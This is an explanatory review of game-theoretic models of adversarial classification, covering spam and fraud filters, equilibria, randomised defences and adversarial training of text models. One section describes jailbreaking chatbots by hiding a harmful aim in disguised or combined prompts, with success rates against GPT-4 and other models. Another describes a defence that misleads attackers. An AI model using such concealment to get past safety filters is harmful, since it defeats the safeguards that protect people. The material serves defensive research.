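$$U^D(G)=-p_a\sum_i p_i\,G_i-(1-p_a)\sum_v C_{fa}(v)\,P_0(v)\,\pi_G(v)$$

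The first part is the expected loss to attackers, where *p_a* is the share of mail that comes from attackers and *p_i* is the probability that an attacker is of type *i*. The second is the expected cost of false alarms, where *P₀*(*v*) is how often honest senders write *v* and *C_fa*(*v*) is the cost of blocking it. Suppose that half of all mail comes from attackers, that 2% of honest mail looks like an urgent bank notice and costs 100 per message to block, and that mild notices are too common in honest mail to be worth blocking. Raising the phisher's cap by 1 then increases the expected loss to phishers by half their share of attackers and reduces the expected cost of false alarms by 0.05. If the defender believes that more than 10% of attackers are phishers, the cap should stay at 5. If the defender believes the share is lower, the best filter never blocks an urgent notice, and in the model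 phishers then send only urgent notices.

Roussillon and Loiseau applied the method to 284,807 credit card transactions and report no results on spam. They replaced the recorded frauds with an imaginary thief who gains the amount of the transaction if it goes through and nothing otherwise. When a false alarm cost 0.6% of a transaction, the filter flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, which limits the thief's average gain to about €70. When it cost 7.4%, the filter flagged about 10% of them, which raises the limit to about €630. The example had only one type of attacker, so it shows how the caps work but doesn't test whether beliefs about attackers' aims improve a filter.

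The method needs little data about honest mail because it learns a few caps instead of a probability for every possible message. It does need the gains and losses of each type of sender. The game assumes that both sides know these, although the defender may not know which type sent a given message.

### A defender unsure of the attacker's utilities and beliefs

Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption too. It gives advice to one side only, and treats the opponent's decision as uncertain in the same way as the weather. Naveiro and colleagues keep Dalvi and colleagues' sum over the possible originals of a message, but they give each original a weight:

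$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x}\Pr\bigl(A^*(x)=x'\bigr)\,P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The weight is the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with *x* will send *x′*. With full information it would always be 0 or 1. To estimate it, the defender works through the spammer's decision:

$$A^*(x)=\arg\max_{a}\ \bigl[\,P_a\,U(\text{blocked},a)+(1-P_a)\,U(\text{delivered},a)\,\bigr]$$

*P_a* is the probability the spammer assigns to the filter blocking the message after change *a*. The defender knows neither *P_a* nor the utilities *U*, so the program draws both at random for each simulated spammer and counts how often each change is the spammer's best choice.

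Suppose that, out of 1,000 simulated spammers who start with the same message, 600 add "meeting", 300 add "minutes" and 100 change nothing. A full-information model that predicted "meeting" would give the version with "minutes" a weight of zero, so the filter would not count the original message at all. The simulation gives that version a weight of 0.3, which lowers the original's contribution to the score by only about 1.2 compared with a weight of 1, so a wrong guess about the spammer does much less harm.

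The distribution for *P_a* is the hardest to choose. It describes what the spammer expects of the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects of spammers, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step and centre the distribution on the probability of spam that a defender aware of attacks would assign to the message, with some spread around it.

On Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, a simulated spammer could add one word to each message. The naive Bayes filter missed 50.0% of the spam, while the new filter missed 17.7% and blocked 1.9% of honest mail. When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the new filter that samples half of the possible originals missed 18.7%, compared with 60.1% for naive Bayes. On emails from Enron, the new filter missed 30.5% of the spam and naive Bayes missed all of it,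 but the new filter also blocked 13.2% of honest mail, which no provider could accept. Naive Bayes blocked 28.3%, so much of the problem probably lies in the underlying filter.

Errors rose as Naveiro and colleagues widened the spread of *P_a*. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, a filter with a wide spread did worse than one that treated those beliefs as known. Allowing for doubt therefore helps the defender only if the doubt is justified. The experiments barely tested doubt about the spammer's utilities, because the defender's assumptions were close to the true values. The spammer gained 5 from a delivered message and lost 0.5 for each added word, while the defender assumed a gain of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a loss between 0.4 and 0.6.

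### Prompts with a hidden aim

Someone who writes to a chatbot can hide an aim that the system would refuse to serve inside a request that looks innocent, for instance by asking for a poem or a metaphor. The defender then has to guess both the aim and the disguise. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025), in *Concealment of Intent*, model this as a game in which the attacker has an aim *i*, chooses a disguise *s*, and sends a prompt *x* that combines them. The model writes a reply *y*, and a filter *D* reads both prompt and reply and blocks the exchange if *D* = 1. The attacker's payoff is

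$$J=w(i)\,u(i,y)\,\bigl(1-D(x,y)\bigr)$$

where *w* is how much the aim matters to the attacker and *u* is how far the reply helps. To solve the game, they set the usefulness of every delivered reply to 1 and fold *w* into the probability *p*(*i*) of each aim, so the payoff becomes the probability of getting past the filter.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same game. It shares all three of the 2025 paper's authors and uses the same running example, the same defence and much of the same wording. It looks like a reworked version of that paper, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

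In both papers the filter has a limited capacity *c*, which the defender spreads over combinations of aim and disguise. In the simplest case, the amount spent on a combination is the probability of catching it. The attacker tries the combinations and uses the weakest disguise for each aim, so the defender does best to protect all the disguises for an aim equally. The papers disagree about how to divide the capacity among aims, and so about the attacker's success rate at equilibrium:

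$$J^*_{2025}=1-\frac{c}{|S|}\sum_i p(i)^2, \qquad J^*_{2026}=1-\frac{c}{|S|}\max_i p(i)$$

|*S*| is the number of disguises. Suppose there are ten, with a capacity of 5 and two aims that have probabilities of 80% and 20%. The 2025 solution divides the capacity in proportion to these probabilities, and the attacker succeeds 66% of the time. Spending everything on the more common aim lowers this to 60%, so the 2025 solution isn't the defender's best choice. The two formulas agree only when all aims are equally likely, and the 2026 version is the correct one. It does mean, though, that the defender leaves the rarer aim completely unprotected.

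If the attacker combines two of the ten disguises, the defender has 45 pairs to protect against, and the attacker's success rate rises from 60% to 91%. Combining three gives 120 combinations and a success rate of 97%. Wu and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that the defender fails completely as the number of combinations grows. That conclusion assumes that learning to catch an aim in one disguise doesn't help with the others. Their more general model allows learning to carry over, which can change the result completely. If it carried over in full, 2 units of capacity would be enough to catch both aims in every disguise. They also note that a reply may become less useful as the disguise becomes more elaborate, an effect the simple game leaves out.

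The 2025 experiments used 100 harmful requests as aims, ten disguises, and four language models from 2023 and early 2024. An automated attacker first tried every combination, then concentrated on the weak points. A language model judged whether each reply that got past the filter would help with the hidden aim. The success rate was 52% on GPT-4 and 21% on Vicuna, a smaller open model. On GPT-3.5 it rose from 20% with two disguises to 45% with ten, and to 50% when the attacker combined two disguises at once. These increases fit the theory, but the rise from 45% to 50% is much smaller than the jump from 60% to 91% in the example, so learning probably carries over between disguises to some extent.

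Wu and colleagues propose a defence that misleads the attacker during this search. The system accepts some harmful requests but gives harmless, uninformative replies, so that a well-protected combination looks like a weak point. The attacker then concentrates on it, and the defender no longer has to spread the capacity over every disguise. According to the formulas, with 100 equally likely aims, ten disguises and a capacity of 5, the attacker succeeds 99.5% of the time without the deception and 95% of the time with it.

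In the experiment, the defence cut the attack success rate by between 40% and 71%, for example from 52% to about 31% on GPT-4. But the researchers made the attacker use the combinations that the defences had handled best, rather than deceiving it into choosing them, so the result shows how much a successful deception would help. Deceiving a real attacker could be difficult, because attackers need useful replies, and one who checks for usefulness would discard an uninformative reply. A false but convincing reply might pass that check, but it could also reach someone who had asked an innocent question in similar words.

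### How each assumption changes the predicted attack

The pill seller's message shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose respelling a word still costs 1, adding a word now also costs 1, and the filter's threshold is 2.5. A spammer who is unsure of the threshold thinks 1.5 and 2.5 are equally likely.

| What the spammer knows | Value of delivery | Predicted message |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and threshold | 5 | Respell "meds" |
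| Shares, unsure of threshold | 5 | Respell "meds" and "cheap" |
| Shares and threshold | 1.5 | Respell "meds" |
| Shares, unsure of threshold | 1.5 | No change |
| Yes-or-no answers, search stopped early | 5 | Add "meeting" and "minutes" |
| Wrongly believes that "Thursday" is enough | 5 | Add "Thursday", and the filter blocks it |

When delivery is worth 5, a spammer who is unsure of the threshold adds a second respelling as a margin of safety. When delivery is worth only 1.5, the same uncertainty makes every disguise lose on average, so the spammer makes no changes. A defender who knows the spammer's costs exactly but not what the spammer knows can't tell whether to expect more changes or fewer.

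The defender's doubt about what the spammer knows changes which messages the defender prepares for, though not the message that arrives. If delivery is worth 5 and the defender is certain that the spammer knows the threshold, the attacker model assigns "Ch3ap m3ds" a probability of zero. If the defender sees a 30% chance that the spammer is unsure of the threshold, that probability rises to 0.3, which is enough for the filter to take the message into account.

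## Who moves first and whether the contest settles

A disguise that works this month may fail next month because the defender has seen it. Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated spammer and filter keep responding to each other on the Ling-Spam messages, to see whether they would reach a point where neither had reason to change. When the spammer could add words, they never reached that point, and the filter's average utility kept switching between two values.

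### Why good words stop working and then recover

After each round, the spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on that round's mail, using the filter's decisions as labels. The spammer uses this model as a stand-in for the real filter and adds the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail in the model. The defender builds the next informed filter on the same model. Dalvi and colleagues checked that the stand-in performed about as well as the real filter.

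In an earlier invented example, the word "meeting" occurred in 30% of honest mail and 2% of spam. It contributes ln(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7, to the log-odds of spam, so spammers gain a lot by adding it. If they all add it, its contribution in the next model is ln(1/0.30), or about +1.2, and the word counts as evidence of spam. Spammers then drop it and use other words. In the next batch only 2% of spam contains it, so its contribution falls back to −2.7 and it is worth adding again.

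The contest never settled, but the informed filter did much better than a plain one in every round, especially when the penalty for blocking an honest message was 1,000.

The cycle also depends on training each new model only on the latest batch. If two batches were combined, "meeting" would appear in about 51% of the spam, and a model trained on both would give the word a share of +0.5. The word would not recover immediately after spammers stopped using it. A provider that trains on years of stored mail might therefore see smaller and slower swings than Dalvi and colleagues did.

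### A game with two word lists

A smaller invented game has the same cycle and is easy to solve. The defender trusts one of two lists of words, A or B, as evidence of honest mail. The attacker copies words from one list, and the message gets through if the defender trusts that list. Getting through is worth 1 to the attacker. Copying A costs 0.2, perhaps because its words fit badly into a sales pitch, and copying B costs nothing. The attacker's payoffs are:

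| | Defender trusts A | Defender trusts B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker copies A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Attacker copies B | 0 | 1 |

The defender loses 1 when the attacker's message gets through and nothing otherwise. If the defender trusts A, the attacker copies A. The defender then switches to B, the attacker copies B, and the defender goes back to A. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one side always wants to switch.

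Each side can stop the other from profiting by a switch if it chooses at random with the right odds. Let *q* be the probability that the defender trusts A, and *r* the probability that the attacker copies A. The attacker has no reason to prefer either list when

$$q-0.2 = 1-q, \quad\text{so}\quad q=0.6$$

The defender has no reason to prefer either when both lists let through equally many messages:

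$$r = 1-r, \quad\text{so}\quad r=0.5$$

At this equilibrium half of the messages get through, and the attacker earns 0.4 on average.

The attacker copies the costly list, A, as often as the free one, B. The cost changes how often the defender trusts each list. If the defender trusted both equally, the attacker would always copy B, and the defender would respond by trusting A. The defender has to trust A just often enough to make up for the cost of copying it. For a cost *c* between 0 and 1, that probability is (1 + *c*)/2. Seeing attackers copy both lists equally often therefore doesn't show that the lists cost the same to copy.

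Likewise, how often the attacker copies A or B depends on the defender's penalties. If trusting B made the provider lose more honest mail, for a penalty of 0.2, the attacker would copy A 60% of the time.

### What is proved about equilibria

The two-list game had to have an equilibrium, because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has one if the players may randomise. Spam filtering is also a finite game when the filter checks for a fixed list of words, but even ten words give 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible filters.

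Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem for the special case where the attacker can either turn a given message into another at a penalty of one unit or cannot do so at all. An equilibrium then always exists, and the time needed to find it grows only polynomially with the number of possible messages. But that number doubles with every word added to the vocabulary, and the calculation requires the exact probability of each message. They left open the general form of the equilibrium.

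One way to make the problem manageable is to fix the filter's form in advance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) describes how Brückner and colleagues did this. Their defender chooses only the weights of, say, a logistic regression, and under certain conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. This fits with the two-list game, because a defender who chooses weights can give a list partial weight instead of randomising.

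Dritsoula and her co-authors allow the defender any filter at all. Their attacker chooses an attack *v*, earns *R*(*v*) from it, and pays a fixed cost *c_d* if the defender detects it:

$$U^A = R(v) - c_d\,\mathbf{1}[\,v\ \text{is flagged}\,]$$

The attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as when a malicious app earns money before the store removes it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, minus a penalty *c_fa* for each false alarm.

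In this game, the defender provably loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag every attack whose reward to the attacker is above some level. With |V| possible attacks, this cuts the number of filters to consider from 2^|V| to |V| + 1. Threshold rules are enough because, at equilibrium, a more rewarding attack is at least as likely to be caught as a less rewarding one, and a random mix of thresholds can produce any such pattern.

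In most cases the defender has to choose the detection threshold at random. An attacker will switch between two attacks only if the expected gain from both is the same, so if one brings in 1 more, its chance of being caught must be higher by 1/*c_d*, where *c_d* is the penalty for detection. In one simulation, the attacker could hit a target up to 100 times, each hit brought in 1, and the penalty was 120. Within the range the defender guards, each further hit raises the chance of detection by 1/120, which cancels the extra reward.

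The attacker's odds follow from the defender's indifference about raising an alarm:

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P_N(v)$$

Here *p* is the probability that a user is an attacker, and *P_N*(*v*) is how often honest users do *v*. The formula holds for attacks that the defender catches only sometimes. Attackers imitate honest users, but only when choosing among the most rewarding attacks. If false alarms become more harmful, the defender raises the thresholds and attackers become bolder.

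The equilibrium is unique unless certain quantities are exactly equal, and even then the defender gets the same payoff at every equilibrium. The defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that payoff whatever the attacker does. This guarantee answers Brückner and Scheffer's worry that an equilibrium offers no protection against an attacker who plays something else, but only for this game, whose payoffs are close to zero-sum.

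Dritsoula and colleagues point out that spam doesn't quite fit their model, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. Roussillon and Loiseau's filter, which caps each attacker's average gain, covers that case, and it too blocks some messages at random.

### When randomising is worth it

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who has two filters and picks one at random for each message. The defender first sets the probability of using each filter. The attacker then observes many decisions, fits a model that imitates them, and attacks one of the filters.

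Suppose the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages, and the defender uses the first with probability *p*. A targeted attack on the first filter always works when that filter is in use. When the other one is in use, it works only if the two agree. The attacker's chances are therefore

$$1-\Delta+p\Delta \ \text{ against the first,}\qquad 1-p\Delta\ \text{ against the second}$$

The attacker picks the option with the better chance of success, so the defender does best with *p* = ½, which leaves a success rate of 1 − Δ/2. The split is always half and half, unlike the 60–40 of the two-list game, because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the filters or on the attacker's costs, which the model leaves out.

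Choosing between two filters at random helps little if both are good. Filters with error rates of 2% and 3% can disagree on at most 5% of messages, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li trained pairs of filters on the Enron emails, giving each filter half of the features. Randomising made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more mail and the two filters became more alike.

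For indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad class of messages and aren't built around one filter's mistakes, they instead advise that the defender should usually use the more accurate filter. The main exception is when randomising leads the attacker towards a filter that is harder to attack. They place ordinary spam nearer to indiscriminate attacks and spear phishing, which is fraud aimed at a chosen person, nearer to targeted ones. The two-list game is close to the best case for randomising, since the two filters are equally good and always disagree about the attacker's messages.

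Randomising is also much less effective if attackers can try again without penalty. A message with a 41% chance of getting through has an 88% chance of getting through at least once in four attempts. Dritsoula and colleagues avoid this problem by including a penalty for detection, such as a store banning the developer of a malicious app. A ban matters much less to a spammer with a supply of disposable accounts.

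### Who leads

The two-list game has different outcomes depending on who commits first and what the other side can see:

| Who commits first | What the other side sees | Messages that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, to one list | The list | 100% |
| Defender, to trusting A 59% of the time | Only the odds | 41% |
| Neither | Nothing | 50% |
| Attacker, to one list | The list | 0% |
| Attacker, to copying each list half the time | Only the odds | 50% |

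In the second row, copying B gives the attacker 0.41 and copying A gives 0.59 − 0.2 = 0.39, so the attacker copies B and gets through 41% of the time. The defender does better than at the Nash equilibrium by announcing the odds and sticking to them. At exactly 60%, the attacker would be indifferent between the two and could do more damage by copying A, so the defender stays just below. Moving first therefore helps the defender only if each draw stays hidden, and does serious harm otherwise.

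A company that publishes a model usually moves first. Attackers can test the model on their own machines for as long as they like, and the company can't take back the copies it has released. Game-theoretic models with the defender as leader fit this case. They predict that attackers will target the published model's particular weaknesses, such as its failure to count a respelling like "m3ds".

The order is reversed when a wave of spam arrives and the provider retrains the filter on it. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, make the attacker the leader for this reason. The attacker chooses a transformation *T* of the bad messages, and the defender then fits the best filter *h_T* to the result. An attacker who foresees this solves

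$$T^e=\arg\max_T \int_{L(h_T)} g(T,x)\,f_b^T(x)\,dx$$

where *f_b^T* is the distribution of bad messages after the change, *L*(*h_T*) is the set of messages that the retrained filter lets through, and *g* is the profit from each of them. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side's move is its best at the point where it makes it. One exists if the set of transformations is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the attacker's gain varies continuously with *T*.

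An attacker who expects the filter to be retrained would have little use for "m3ds". Honest senders hardly ever write it, so the retrained filter would treat it as strong evidence of spam. Adding "meeting" would still help as long as fewer than 30% of spam messages contain the word, because the filter would still count it as a sign of honest mail. The attacker-led model therefore predicts that spammers will use ordinary words in moderation, while the defender-led model predicts tricks that exploit a particular filter.

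Such restraint makes sense for a single spammer, or for a few who cooperate. When thousands compete, each gains by overusing a good word now, while all of them share the loss when the filter learns it. Real spam may therefore look more like the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' game than like this equilibrium.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues tested their model on simulated numbers rather than emails. Honest items had values around 5 and bad items had values around 1, and the filter at first misclassified only 0.22% of them. The attacker could multiply the bad values by any factor within a set range. Each undetected item was worth 1 to the attacker, minus a penalty for every unit the attacker had moved it. With no penalty or a small one, even the refitted filter missed a significant share of bad items. At a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the attacker's gain was already close to zero and the filter's error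 began to fall sharply. The error was also close to zero by the time the penalty reached 0.7.

A defender can sometimes raise this penalty. For example, a lender who checks whether applicants own their homes makes it harder to lie about owning one. The defender also decides what to measure before the game starts. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend choosing features by how well they work at equilibrium, because a feature that separates spam perfectly today is a poor choice if spammers can easily change it.

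Secrecy can delay the attacker's response. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a network defender who first counts only visits to a valuable server and then secretly starts to measure failed connections too. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know and fell once the attacker found out. Once both sides had adjusted, the defender was still better off than at the start, but by much less.

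In most real contests, each side sometimes moves first. A provider that retrains its spam filter every week is responding to what spammers have already done, but between updates the filter is fixed and the spammers respond to it. Which order of play gives the more accurate model probably depends on whether an attacker cares about the messages sent before the next update or after it.

### A defender who keeps finding and repairing failures

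Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated testing and repair is enough to protect an AI system. They start with a finite set of *N* attacks, each of which may be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the tools the system can use. Protection is complete when the defence works against every attack in the set.

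They make three assumptions. Every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found in each round, the defender repairs whatever testers find before the next round, and later updates never undo a repair. An attack then survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. Adding this up over all attacks limits the probability that any of them is left:

$$P(\text{some attack still works after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

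This goes to zero, so the defence eventually becomes complete with probability 1. With 10,000 attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,220 rounds are enough for 95% confidence.

The bound depends on *N* only through its logarithm, but ε usually shrinks as *N* grows. If testers try one of the 10,000 attacks at random in each round, ε is 1 in 10,000, and finding them all takes about 98,000 rounds on average. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks greatly reduce this number. If the same attacks form 100 equal families and one discovery is enough to repair a family, the average falls to about 520 rounds.

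The result is weaker when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because a new version of the system accepts longer conversations. Each attack is still eventually fixed, but there may never be a time when all of them are, and a patient attacker needs only one that still works.

The assumption that repairs last rules out the spam cycle, because a defender who stops trusting list A and later goes back to it has undone a repair. Keeping both repairs would mean trusting neither list, which could block a lot of honest mail. The coverage theorems don't count blocked honest mail against a filter, so a filter that blocked everything would satisfy them. Majumdar and Chavan address this separately, proposing that every update should pass tests on a growing collection of past attacks and on a collection of harmless inputs that it must let through.

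The second half of their paper asks how much protection is worth buying. The defender leads by choosing a rate *m* of finding weaknesses before attackers do and a rate μ of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees both and chooses an effort *a*, which costs *c_A* per unit and finds a weakness at the rate *ra*. Access is worth *v* per unit of time, so the attacker's payoff is

$$U_A=\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-c_A\,a$$

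The fraction is the probability that the attacker wins the race, and 1/μ is how long access lasts on average. The first bit of effort brings in *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit. If that is no more than *c_A*, the attacker does best not to try, so the condition for deterrence is

$$m\mu \ge \theta, \qquad \theta=\frac{vr}{c_A}$$

In the main numerical example, θ is 4 and both rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of breaking in. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one deters the attacker.

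Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. In one case, discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2, and the defender's best plan is to raise the discovery rate to about 1.09 and the repair rate to about 1.63 and accept a break-in one time in three. If repair becomes cheaper while the defender is paying for both, break-ins become shorter but no rarer, because the defender spends less on discovery.

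Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and didn't fit them to real attacks. The assumed payoff also describes some attackers better than others. Someone who has taken over an email assistant loses access when the defender repairs the weakness, so faster repair makes the attack less attractive. But an attacker who wanted one harmful answer from a chatbot keeps that answer after the repair. If a success brings a single gain of *V* instead of an income over time, the same calculation gives the condition *m* ≥ *Vr*/*c_A*. This condition doesn't depend on the speed of repair, so the defender can deter the attacker only by finding the weakness first.

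## The attacker assumed inside adversarial training

A defender can run adversarial training without stating what attackers want or what they give up by making a change. But the training program has to alter its examples somehow, and the way it does so amounts to an attacker model. Many programs for text simulate an attacker that could not exist outside training, because it alters numbers inside the model and never produces a message that anyone could send.

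### Moving embeddings along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted a method from image recognition by leaving the words alone and adding a small vector to each word's embedding. Finding the most damaging vector exactly is infeasible for a neural network. Near the original text, however, the loss changes roughly in a straight line, so the most damaging step of a given length points along the gradient:

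$$r_t=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g_t=\nabla_{w_t}L$$

Here *w_t* is the embedding of the *t*-th word and *r_t* is the vector added to it. The vector *g* joins the gradients for all the words, and ‖*g*‖ is its length. ε sets the total length of the step for the whole text, and the words that affect the loss most get the largest share. The defender then trains the model on both the original and the perturbed embeddings.

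Suppose a text has one word, with the embedding (0.5, 0.1), and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ε at 0.5, the step is (0.3, 0.4) and the new embedding is (0.8, 0.5). This matches a real word only if the vocabulary contains one with exactly that embedding. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) used a vocabulary of 87,008 words, each with an embedding of 256 numbers, so almost every point in the space lies between words.

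Rounding perturbed embeddings to the nearest word doesn't help, because it would usually restore the original text. Barham and Feizi report that the perturbed embeddings tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other. Attacks that aren't limited to small steps have a similar problem. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that embeddings optimised to attack reasoning models lost their effect when mapped to the nearest real tokens (words or parts of words).

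The simulated attacker therefore knows every parameter of the model and slightly changes the embedding of every word, which no one could do by typing. Training against this attacker can still be useful, because it teaches the model to give similar answers for similar embeddings, which tends to help with new texts. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) write in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* that Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data, and no longer as a defence.

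When Sato and colleagues reproduced the method on IMDB reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.05% to 6.12%. When they added random vectors instead, the error rate fell to 6.74%, so about a third of the improvement may not depend on an attacker.

A variant called virtual adversarial training compares the model's answers before and after the perturbation instead of using the correct label. The simulated attacker tries to change the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Because this method needs no labels, the defender can also train on unlabelled reviews. With 50,000 of them, the error rate fell to 5.69%.

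### Steps towards real words

Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could read as substitutions, so they allowed only steps built from directions towards real words. For a word with embedding *w*, the direction towards another word *k* and the permitted perturbation are

$$d_k=\frac{w_k-w}{\lVert w_k-w\rVert},\qquad r=\sum_k \alpha_k d_k$$

The weights α follow the gradient of the loss, as the perturbation did before, and ε again sets the overall size. To save computation, the program uses only the nearest words, for example the nearest ten.

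They expected this restriction to make the classifier worse, but on four of five datasets it had a lower error rate than with unrestricted steps:

| Error rate | No perturbation | Any direction | Towards real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Short film reviews | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| News topics | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
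| Encyclopaedia topics | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The perturbations also became easier to interpret. In one negative review, the largest perturbation pointed from "this" to "that", and making the swap in "this sorry movie" changed the prediction to positive. In a positive review, the program moved "better" towards "worse". Sato and colleagues present this second change as a success because a reader can see why it would raise the loss. It is less convincing as an attack, since a review that says "worse" may actually be negative, while the training program still labels it positive. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, so searching among a word's nearest neighbours easily leads to this problem.

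Barham and Feizi point out that the weights can also be negative, which moves a word away from its neighbours. Even positive weights can blend several directions. In the example with the gradient (3, 4), suppose one neighbour lies in the direction (1, 0) and another in (0, 1). The method gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so the step is (0.3, 0.4), the same as without the restriction, and it leads to neither word.

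Their own method first computes the unrestricted perturbation *r* and then projects it onto the single neighbour direction that fits it best:

$$\hat r=(r\cdot u^*)\,u^*,\qquad u^*=\arg\max_{u}\; r\cdot u$$

The maximum is over the directions *u* to the nearest words. In the example, the products are 0.3 and 0.4, so the program picks the second neighbour and moves the word by (0, 0.4). It then keeps only the largest perturbations, which covered a quarter of the words in the experiments, and leaves the other words unchanged.

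Projection made the perturbed reviews more natural than the earlier methods did, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 122.5 with unrestricted steps, 123.9 with Sato's method and 119.0 with projection. Accuracy was nearly the same across the three methods, at 93.54% with projection and 93.58% with either earlier method, compared with 92.69% without adversarial training. Barham and Feizi take their results as a strong sign that more realistic perturbations make better regularisers. The comparison between methods doesn't support that claim, although changing fewer words did help within their own method.

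Projection makes the direction readable, but an attacker still couldn't make the change. If the second neighbour is 1.5 away, for example, a step of 0.4 covers only about a quarter of the distance. These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary texts, so they don't show whether the classifiers became harder to attack.

### Training on texts that an attacker could send

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained on complete word substitutions instead. Their attack, A2T, ranks words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler needs an extra forward pass for every word. A2T then replaces words in that order, drawing substitutes from embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. Like TextFooler, it checks each substitute's part of speech and how far the text has changed.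 A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, about a third of TextFooler's time.

The training objective is the loss on the original text plus the loss on the altered one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\bigr]$$

*A* is the attack program, and Yoo and Qi set α to 1. They trained the model for one ordinary pass through the data, then three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial pass, they ran A2T against the current model to produce altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. A larger share didn't make the model more robust. The altered texts stay the same during each pass while the model changes, so the model trains on attacks against a slightly older version of itself.

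Attacks on different kinds of language system often use the same small edits to characters, words or tokens, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out. That gives some reason to hope that training against one attack will help against others. Yoo and Qi tested this with programs that hadn't taken part in the training. The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after training with A2T:

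| Attack | IMDB reviews | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| SememePSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

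Training helped most against A2T. It also helped noticeably against all the other attacks on IMDB reviews, but on the other three datasets most of them succeeded almost as often as before, and TextFooler succeeded slightly more often on Yelp reviews. TextFooler is the most informative comparison because it draws its substitutes from the same kind of embeddings as A2T. Yoo and Qi strictly limited how much A2T could change a text, so TextFooler probably succeeded with changes that A2T would have rejected. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes adversarial training as strengthening robustness to the types of attack used in training.

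A defence can also look much better when it is tested on altered texts that fooled another model than when it is attacked directly. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews that had fooled ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model itself, it succeeded 66% of the time. Adversarial training may not account for all of the 94%, because Jin and colleagues found that an ordinary second model also classified most such reviews correctly.

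Defenders can get some of the protection of adversarial training without simulating an attacker. Training on reviews translated into German and back lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the drop from training with A2T. On sentence pairs, the same method lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 48.3%, a much smaller share of the drop from training with A2T.

Training on random changes can work better when they closely resemble the attack. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tests attacks that change only how a text is split into tokens, not its spelling. Under attack, a small Llama model fine-tuned in the usual way fell from 94% accuracy to 6.1%, while one fine-tuned on random splits fell only to 69.6%. Training on random splits exposes the model to the kind of change the attacker makes, without a search for the worst one.

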